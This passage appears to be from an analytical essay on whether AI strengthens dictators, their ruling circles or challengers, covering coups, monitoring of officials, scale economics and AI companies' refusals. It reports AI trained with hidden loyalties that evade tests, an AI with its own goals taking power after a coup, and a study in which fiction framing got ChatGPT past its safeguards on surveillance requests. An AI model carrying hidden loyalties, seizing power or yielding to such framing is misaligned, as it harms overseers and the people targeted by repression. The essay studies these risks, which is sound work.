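Vouching lets a group grow without everyone meeting everyone. If each introduction is 95 percent reliable, a chain of five is only about 77 percent reliable (0.95⁵). Honest people can also vouch for a fraud. Reilly first heard of the Trust's opportunities from Maria Shults, an exiled general's niece who sincerely believed in it. Requiring two sponsors for each newcomer reduces this risk but slows growth. If every member can sponsor one person a month, a group of ten could grow to 640 in six months with one sponsor per newcomer, but only to about 114 with two.

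A shared secret, such as a phrase agreed in person, can expose a cloned voice on the phone within seconds. But if the whole group uses one phrase, any informer in it can pass the phrase to the police. If 2 percent of applicants are informers, a group of 30 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. Giving each pair of members a separate phrase would avoid this, but 30 people would need 435 phrases.

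Cryptographic identity works better for large groups. Each member signs messages with a secret digital key, and others can check that a message came from the holder of the same key as before. This stops an outsider from impersonating a known member, unless the police have seized the member's phone. A valid signature doesn't show that the member was honest to begin with. A key used for years also links everything its owner signed, so one arrest can undo his anonymity. Proof of personhood, which checks that a member is human, would keep out software but not human informers.

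AI tools that look for fakes have the same base-rate problem as police looking for organizers. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of AI personas and wrongly flags 5 percent of real people. Among 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are personas, it flags 90 personas and 45 real people. If the group rejects them all, it loses 45 supporters, but only about 1.2 percent of the remaining applicants are personas, and the chance that a group of 30 contains one falls from 96 to about 29 percent. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were personas, nearly three quarters of those rejected would be genuine.

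Existing tools may do much worse than this. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular content filters on scam conversations, and the filters caught none, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. The filters are designed to detect harmful content, not whether the writer is human, so the result is weak evidence about purpose-built detectors. Warnings can also spread distrust. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that people who see content labeled as falsified or incomplete also trust authentic content less.

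### Impersonating officials

Challengers can use impersonation too. In December 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny telephoned one of the security agents involved in poisoning him, pretended to be a senior official's aide, and got the man to discuss the operation at length. Navalny did this without AI, but in 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and other officials.

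A convincing fake could also do real harm to a government, because police and soldiers act on orders from people they may never have met. But a government can check identities much more easily than a secret movement can. It can keep a list of its employees, issue them with cards and secure phones, and require a second officer to confirm an unusual order. A secret movement that kept such a list would risk exposing its members to the police. Trusting the wrong caller may embarrass a government agent's service, but it may send an activist and his friends to prison.

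The ruler's advantage is smaller when there is no time to check whether an order is real. A unit facing a crowd, for example, may have only minutes to decide whether to obey an order to withdraw. The advantage is also smaller among senior officials who are considering abandoning him, because they can't use his official channels to find out whom to trust.

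## Does AI help a dictator or the ruling circle around him?

A dictator usually has most reason to fear the senior officials who might abandon him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, or 11 percent, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy.

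The balance between coups and mass protest as threats to dictators may have shifted since 2008. In early 2020, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright wrote that mass protest had become the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime, according to Democracy Digest. But soldiers have since overthrown governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. The two threats also overlap, because an uprising often succeeds only when officers change sides, as they did in Madagascar in 2025.

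### What allies need to restrain a dictator

A dictator can take back the offices and money he shares with his allies, and no court will stop him. His main reason to keep his word is that the allies might act together to remove him. Like protesters, they face a coordination problem, since a minister who objects alone will probably go to prison.

When a dictator acts in secret, his allies may miss a broken promise, or rebel because they wrongly think he broke one. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictatorships survive by reducing these problems. Allies who meet regularly under known rules can more easily see whether the dictator is keeping his promises.

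Suppose a dictator would gain 10 by taking over an ally's ministry and lose 100 if he were removed from office. He will leave the ministry alone if taking it brings more than a 10 percent risk of removal. That risk is the chance that his allies find out multiplied by the chance that they then act together. If the allies rely on rumor, those chances might be 30 and 10 percent, so the risk is 3 percent. If they sit on a council that meets every week, the chances might be 90 and 50 percent, so the risk is 45 percent.

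Boix and Svolik stress that such institutions work only while the allies' threat of rebellion is credible. If the dictator builds a private guard that cuts the chance of joint action to 5 percent, the risk falls to 4.5 percent. He can then take the ministry even though the council sees him do it. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes them potential challengers. On this view, a defense minister who commands troops limits a dictator much more than a council with no budget does.

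AI could help either a dictator or his allies. Allies who can see the treasury's records could use it to spot a diverted payment, while a dictator who can read their messages could use it to keep them from acting on what they find.

### Why a ruler may want allies who can punish him

A ruler without such allies may struggle to recruit supporters. People who help a leader win power expect a reward, but once he has beaten his rivals he is tempted to withhold it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a ruler who collects revenue, faces occasional challengers, and needs captains to fight for him.

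An absolute ruler in this model deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain stops fighting for him, but the others never hear about it. A ruler with a court brings the captains together, so they learn how he treats each of them. They can tell something is wrong if even one courtier is unexpectedly absent. If they all stop trusting him because of a complaint, he faces the next challenger alone.

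Myerson's equations show how much a court can help a ruler. Suppose the ruler collects 100 a year, a challenger with 50 captains arrives every five years on average, a battle costs each captain 1, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the captains in the battle. An absolute ruler can credibly keep at most 50 captains, which gives him an even chance. If he had more, he would gain by quietly dropping some, and the captains know this. A ruler with a court can credibly keep the number that suits him best, about 137, and wins 73 percent of his battles. Just before a battle, he can expect about 50 percent more from power than the absolute ruler can, after paying his captains.

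A dictator who uses AI to stop his officials from sharing information with each other may therefore weaken himself. They are less able to plot against him, but they also have less reason to believe his promises and to fight for him when a rival appears. He avoids this problem only if machines can do their work.

### How plotters make success look certain

Plotters also need many people to expect them to win. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game among soldiers. Most officers are not committed to either side. They want to avoid fighting other soldiers or ending up with the losers, so they support the side they think the others will support. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact".

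This explains why plotters so often seize a broadcaster. Soldiers in every barracks hear the announcement, and each commander knows that the others have heard it too. The broadcast also shows that the plotters have taken a guarded building and still hold it.

During the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, soldiers took over state television and forced a presenter to read their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call on a presenter's phone and urged his supporters to go into the streets. Undecided officers could now see that the president was free and that the plotters did not control every channel. The coup had largely collapsed by morning.

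### Watching the officials

Before any broadcast, plotters have to sound out colleagues, and AI makes that more dangerous. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky (2026) points out that an AI system can flag a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants. Such a system might also let a dictator appoint more capable people. Dictators have often preferred mediocre loyalists because a talented general is better placed to start a coup.

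Leaders can use the same tools against officials who merely delay carrying out orders. Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what civil servants think or do. AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

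Software can find plotters more easily in a small ruling circle than in a whole population. Suppose one of 20 top officials is plotting, and the software correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of loyal officials. About 84 percent of its accusations will be right, compared with about one in a thousand when it looks for ten organizers among a million people with the same accuracy. If its accuracy falls to 90 percent, about a third of its accusations against the officials will be right.

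However, each mistake does more damage, because a dictator who purges a loyal general shows the others that loyalty won't protect them. As with protest organizers, there are few past cases to train the software on, and senior officials may know enough about the system to avoid it.

Officials can sometimes defeat such a system politically. China's Zero Trust program compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, probably because it was too effective. The case is better evidence about corruption than about coups, because embezzlers leave records of payments and property, while generals can plot in person without leaving such records. A dictator who feared for his life would also probably defend the program more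 firmly than local governments did.

### How better monitoring could bring a coup forward

Monitoring weakens the threat that made the dictator keep his promises. In the earlier example, if monitoring cuts the chance that the allies act together from 50 to 10 percent, his risk from taking the ministry falls from 45 to 9 percent, and he now gains by taking it. He may not have planned this when he bought the software, but his allies can work out that his incentives have changed.

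Some members of the ruling circle may plot a coup while they still can. Suppose a general's position is worth 60 to him, but only 10 after a purge. A coup would bring him 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With an even chance of success, plotting is worth 50, so he stays loyal as long as he expects to keep his position. Then he learns that a new system will make plotting hopeless within a year, and he thinks the dictator will be 40 percent likely to purge him after that. Loyalty is now worth only 40 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10), so he prefers to plot at once.

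A dictator can reduce this danger by installing the system secretly, or in steps too small to justify a coup. Svolik describes how successful dictators take power from their allies little by little, until the allies can no longer threaten them. A dictator could also offer the general a reward for accepting the system, but the general would have to trust him to keep providing it afterwards.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI monitoring of officials has prevented or provoked any coups. The theory suggests that a dictator is in the most danger after his allies learn about the monitoring system but before it works.

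### The people who run the system

Dictators have long depended on guards who could turn on them. In August 2023, the commander of Gabon's presidential guard, General Brice Oligui Nguema, overthrew President Ali Bongo. Gunitsky and Schneier expect similar power to go to the engineers who maintain a dictator's AI, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the guards of the Roman emperors. These engineers would decide which threats to report to the dictator and in what form. They could make a deal with a challenger and delay warnings by a few hours, and the dictator might lack the technical knowledge to notice.

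They could also pass on the system's findings. If the system lists wavering officials for the dictator to watch, a plotter could use that list to decide whom to approach. Sounding people out is one of the most dangerous parts of a conspiracy, and the plotter could skip much of it.

Gunitsky finds signs that governments already treat technical staff as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin let them defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. These concessions are only weak evidence that engineers could threaten a ruler, since Russia also needed programmers for its economy and its war. Engineers don't command troops, and few officers would recognize their names, so they probably threaten a ruler more by helping a rival than by trying to take power themselves.

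A dictator can have two teams check each other, as many dictators have done with rival security services. But he then needs more experts he can trust, and when the teams' AI systems give different answers, he has to decide which to believe.

Governments that rent AI from abroad depend on foreigners instead. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's main AI data center. Gunitsky compares such suppliers to the foreign soldiers who guarded Byzantine emperors. A foreign company is unlikely to seize power, but its own government can make it cut off service. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone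 until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

### Fake orders and doubtful presidents

Four years before his guard removed him, Bongo survived a coup attempt in which a video played a part. He had suffered a stroke in October 2018 and had hardly appeared in public since. He looked so odd in his recorded New Year's address that some opponents called it a deepfake. On January 7, 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station, said the address had reinforced doubts about his ability to govern, and called on the public to rise up. Hardly anyone joined them, and loyal forces retook the station within hours. Later analysis found no clear evidence that the video was fake. The soldiers may well have acted without it, but the case suggests that a real video can help plotters if people suspect it is fake.

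Plotters could also use AI to fake a recording announcing that a respected general had joined them. Once officers know that anyone can make such a recording, it should persuade fewer of them. Holding the television station is still convincing, because other soldiers can go and see who controls the building.

A fake order may work better if it requires very little. A commander who hears what sounds like his superior telling him to keep his troops in barracks might obey because waiting seems safe, and plotters often need nothing more from him. Otherwise, confusion probably favors the ruler, since officers who can't tell what is happening have little reason to join a revolt. But the ruler may struggle to prove that he is alive and free. Viewers today could much more easily dismiss a video call like the one Erdoğan made during the 2016 coup attempt as fake.

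### Seizing power with few helpers

Coups staged without AI need people to help carry them out. Tom Davidson begins AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) by describing how such coups work. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could let plotters do without most of their helpers. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects the most likely to try, and think these plotters could succeed even in an established democracy.

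In one route to seizing power, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. In another, somebody trains AI to have a secret loyalty that tests miss, and the government then installs it in the army. In the third, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons development. Forethought's analysis is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields.

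Such a coup would avoid much of the problem Singh describes, because copies of a model with the same loyalty would all take the same side, while soldiers have to guess what the others will do. But because the copies are the same, a rival who finds a flaw or steals the right password could turn them all against the plotter at once, which rarely happens with human soldiers.

Some governments already want to replace people who might disobey. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state network RT, as saying that some of its presenters do not exist and that the police won't search their homes. AI presenters also won't interrupt the news with an antiwar sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian state television in 2022. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. But replacing presenters and clerks is much easier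 than replacing an army. Plotters who captured the presenter software could also broadcast their statement without threatening anyone.

One objection to Forethought's argument is that people have to agree to the automation before it is complete. A general ordered to hand his tanks over to software, like the general who hears about the monitoring system, may refuse or join a coup while he still has troops. Secret loyalties could get around this, because officers would believe they were installing software that obeys the law, but the engineers would have to hide the loyalty from colleagues and testers. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties and broader access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

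The plotter might also lose control of the AI. An online commenter on Forethought's report argued that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power. This risk gives a would-be dictator a selfish reason to hesitate.

### Seeing is not enforcing

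Until machines can make arrests, a dictator who discovers a plot still has to send someone to stop it. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on henchmen to carry out coercion, and those henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

Russia had a problem of this kind in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary company, occupied the army's headquarters in Rostov and sent an armed column toward Moscow. Viktor Zolotov, the commander of Russia's National Guard, later said the authorities had known from leaks that a mutiny was coming. Aircraft attacked the column, but most ground forces along the way did little to stop it. It halted about 200 kilometers from the capital only because Prigozhin accepted a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later.

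Zolotov had an obvious reason to claim that the mutiny had not surprised him, and some commanders may have been waiting for orders rather than refusing to fight. Still, if he was telling the truth, better surveillance would have helped President Vladimir Putin less than a few brigades determined to fight would have. Gunitsky draws a different lesson from the same events, which is that Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening, and a future ruler may depend on software that its operators can slow down.

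Lian's argument applies to a dictator whose enforcers are human, and Forethought's to one who no longer needs them, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A dictator between these two stages may learn about more disloyalty than he can safely punish. Suppose software flags 30 of his 100 senior officers as wavering. If he arrests all 30, he needs the other 70 to carry out the arrests and to believe that he won't come for them next. If he does nothing and the number leaks, each of the 30 learns that he has 29 possible allies.

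## Who gains more from scale in data and computing?

Strong economies of scale in AI would favor rulers, who have more people to watch than challengers do, and more data and money to watch them with. An operation has economies of scale when it costs less per unit or works better as it grows. For example, software that watches a hundred generals can watch a million civil servants without being rewritten.

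### Three advantages of size

One advantage of scale is that it spreads fixed costs over more people. Suppose a surveillance system costs 100 million dollars to build, plus one dollar a year for each person it watches. In its first year, it costs 101 dollars per person in a country of a million people, but two dollars per person in a country of 100 million.

Much of the cost of running AI rises with use. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that having a model examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's roughly 100 million security cameras would cost about 30 billion dollars a year at early 2026 prices. That is about 300 dollars per camera, and a shopkeeper with one camera would pay the same rate as the government.

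The usefulness of data can also grow faster than its coverage. To follow someone from one place to another, the police need a camera at both. If they have cameras at 30 percent of places, chosen at random, they capture both ends of about 9 percent of trips. Tripling the coverage to 90 percent raises that share to 81 percent, nine times as many trips.

The third advantage comes from linking databases. Ten databases make 45 possible pairs. China's Zero Trust program compared more than 150, which make over 11,000 pairs. Most pairs reveal nothing useful, but a single one can be enough. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs. It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people they considered high-risk were about to travel.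 Challengers sometimes obtain leaked records, but they can't make airlines and banks keep supplying new ones.

### A simple contest

A formula that economists use for contests helps to show when these advantages matter. Let R be the ruler's resources and C the challengers', and let A and B be how much each side achieves with one unit of resources. The ruler's chance of prevailing is

AR / (AR + BC).

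Suppose the ruler has 80 units (R), the challengers have 20 (C), and their productivity levels, A and B, both start at 1. The ruler then has an 80 percent chance of winning. If AI makes both sides five times as productive, his chance is 400 / (400 + 100), which is still 80 percent. His chance depends only on the ratio of AR to BC, so AI that multiplies A and B equally doesn't change it.

Now suppose that either side can buy the AI at a fixed price, and that it makes the buyer's remaining resources five times as productive. At a price of 30 units, the challengers can't afford it because they have only 20. The ruler buys it, has 50 units left, and competes with the equivalent of 250 units against 20. His chance of winning rises to 93 percent.

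| Price of the AI | Who buys it | Ruler's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 80% |
| 1 | Both | 81% |
| 10 | Both | 88% |
| 30 | Only the ruler | 93% |
| 70 | Neither | 80% |

The challengers gain from buying only if the price is below 16. At 16, they would have four units left, worth 20, the same as they started with. The ruler gains at any price below 64. Even when both sides buy, the price hurts the challengers more because it takes a larger share of what they have.

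The formula leaves out Olson's minimum cost of organization. If challengers need the equivalent of 50 units to mount any challenge, the ruler in this example was safe before AI. Free AI that makes both sides five times as productive gives the challengers the equivalent of 100 units and lowers his chance of winning from 100 to 80 percent. The formula also treats each side's resources as fixed, although people may refuse to join a movement they expect to lose.

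### What police data did for Chinese firms

Chinese police hold huge amounts of street video that nobody can buy, and firms that work for them can use it to train facial recognition software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this access helps firms develop new products.

The researchers compared police contracts that probably came with different amounts of data. Comparing firms with and without police contracts would be misleading, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, since a dense network records the same faces many times. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and not for 532. The researchers then counted the software products each firm registered before and after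 that contract.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) than they would have with other police contracts, an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. They also produced about 2.9 more products for government use (about 1.7 to 4.2), an increase of 51.9 percent. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

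The two groups of firms had been on similar paths before their contracts, which supports the view that the data caused the later difference between them. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but adjusting for this barely changed the commercial result. However, the researchers could not see what data each firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Their program for sorting products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time, although stricter sorting gave similar results.

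Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe a feedback loop in which surveillance supplies data, the data improve AI, and better AI improves surveillance. The Chinese results support the claim that the data improve AI, and *AI-tocracy* found that police purchases of surveillance software reduced some unrest. Karpa and colleagues also argue that censorship slows innovation by restricting the flow of information, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

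This evidence is about facial recognition, for which the state has data that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. The advantage is probably smaller for language models, which learn largely from public text.

### What makes size matter less

Patel assumes that a given level of AI becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the cost of monitoring America's cameras would fall from 30 billion dollars to 300 million in two years. In the contest example, if the initial price were 30, the challengers could afford it after little more than three months, and the ruler's chance of winning would fall back to 82 percent after a year.

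But lower prices also let governments use data they already have but never read. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, which receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. Patel's estimate uses a price of ten cents per million tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text or images. At that price, a model could read all four million reports for about $2,000 if each takes 5,000 tokens.

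More data also brings diminishing returns. Suppose software wrongly flags 10,000 people in a population of a million, and each doubling of the training data cuts that number by a fifth. The first doubling spares 2,000 people. The tenth spares only about 270 and requires 512 times as much new data as the first. A ruler with a thousand times more data than a rival would have better software, but far less than a thousand times better.

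Challengers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), models close to the leaders cost 30 to 60 percent as much to use.

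A four-month lag may not matter much in a long contest. If AI doubles each side's productivity every year, challengers who are four months behind get about 20 percent less from each unit of resources. The ruler's chance of winning in the example rises only from 80 to 83 percent. However, these comparisons cover only models that companies have released, and a government might get access to stronger ones. Running a large model also costs much more than downloading it, so the activists' shortage of money and computing power that Cevallos described remains a problem even when the model is free.

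Exports reduce the advantage that large states have over small ones. A company that spends $100 million developing a surveillance system and sells it to 50 governments needs only $2 million from each to cover that cost. The ready-made packages that Carrozza and colleagues describe therefore also make small rulers stronger against their own challengers.

Challengers may also have a much smaller task. A ruler who wants to find every organizer in a country of 50 million has to watch nearly everyone, while a movement may only need to reach 500,000 sympathizers. If both spend one dollar per person, the ruler needs 100 times as much money. But the movement will probably have to spend more per person, because it first has to find people who hide their views, and a message to the wrong person may end up with the police.

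### Companies that can refuse

A few companies supply the strongest models, and they can turn customers away. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance (WBUR, 2026). The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, under a power that Patel says was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment. He notes that a government can also delay power plant permits, bring antitrust cases or pressure a company's suppliers. Anthropic's refusal did not cover every military use, and WBUR reported that the armed forces still used its AI in a major operation in the Middle East.

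OpenAI has disclosed that users with apparent links to the Chinese government tried several times to get ChatGPT's help with surveillance. In 2025 it banned one user who proposed a system for tracking Uyghurs and another who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government used the tools.

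OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group of banned accounts, whose users wrote in terms typical of China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to design software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

An AI model's refusal to help does not necessarily stop an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also reported that teams in one province had tried open-weight models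 such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. This fits Patel's argument that governments can get around a company's restrictions by waiting for an open model that is good enough. If open models stay about four months behind, a refusal may delay a government by only about four months.

These disclosures cover only accounts that OpenAI caught and chose to write about. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested the chatbot from outside between March and May 2026. They wrote 110 requests, including some for camera network plans, facial recognition code and methods for profiling activists. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used tricks meant to get around safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction.

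ChatGPT gave guidance most often on systems that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as social credit schemes (11 of 12 requests), and least often on disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). In one case it said it could not help with suppressing dissidents, then described how a government could combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify organizers.

Hussain and Vincent caution that they tested only one chatbot and that their requests were not a representative sample. Some requests were close to ordinary technical work, such as monitoring the drivers of a vehicle fleet. The plain requests asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code, which is far less than a working system. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards were leaky, but weaker evidence that a police force with its own engineers would gain much from using ChatGPT.

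Having few providers makes it easier to deny AI to rulers, but also easier for rulers to deny it to everyone else. Suppose each provider has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing to help with repression. The chance that all of them refuse is about 51 percent with three providers (0.8³) and 11 percent with ten. If a ruler has the same independent 80 percent chance of pressuring each provider into cutting off his opponents, these are also his chances of cutting them off from every provider.

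Roberts told Truex that AI has concentrated information in a few sources again, as television did when there were only a few channels. China can block ChatGPT and control the models available in the country, which most people will use. This could give a ruler the economies of scale in information control that Edmond had in mind. Roberts added that more competition between AI companies might change this.

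### Where size decides the outcome

Scale gives rulers the largest advantage in tasks that require covering nearly everyone or that use records only a state can collect. Cheaper AI doesn't help challengers check every airline booking against police files, because nobody will sell them the files.

A movement can do much of its own work with an adequate model. If a model already translates a leaflet well, one ten times as large won't improve the translation much. Mozilla found that open and closed models can both do tasks that take less than eight hours, which probably covers most of what a small group of organizers needs.

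A short lag matters more when one side's AI works directly against the other's. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. If a ruler's model finds a flaw in organizers' phones, the police may need only a few days to copy the contacts stored on them. An open model that can find the same flaw four months later is then of little use to the organizers.

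Even a large operation can achieve little if people ignore it. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also described harassment that had driven some dissidents to post less or give up, which suggests the operation did better when it concentrated on a few people.

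Challengers who win may inherit the ruler's advantages. Carrozza and colleagues point out that a facial recognition network is difficult to remove once a government has connected it to the national identity system, whoever is in power. To remove it, a new government would have to give up a tool it could use against its own opponents.
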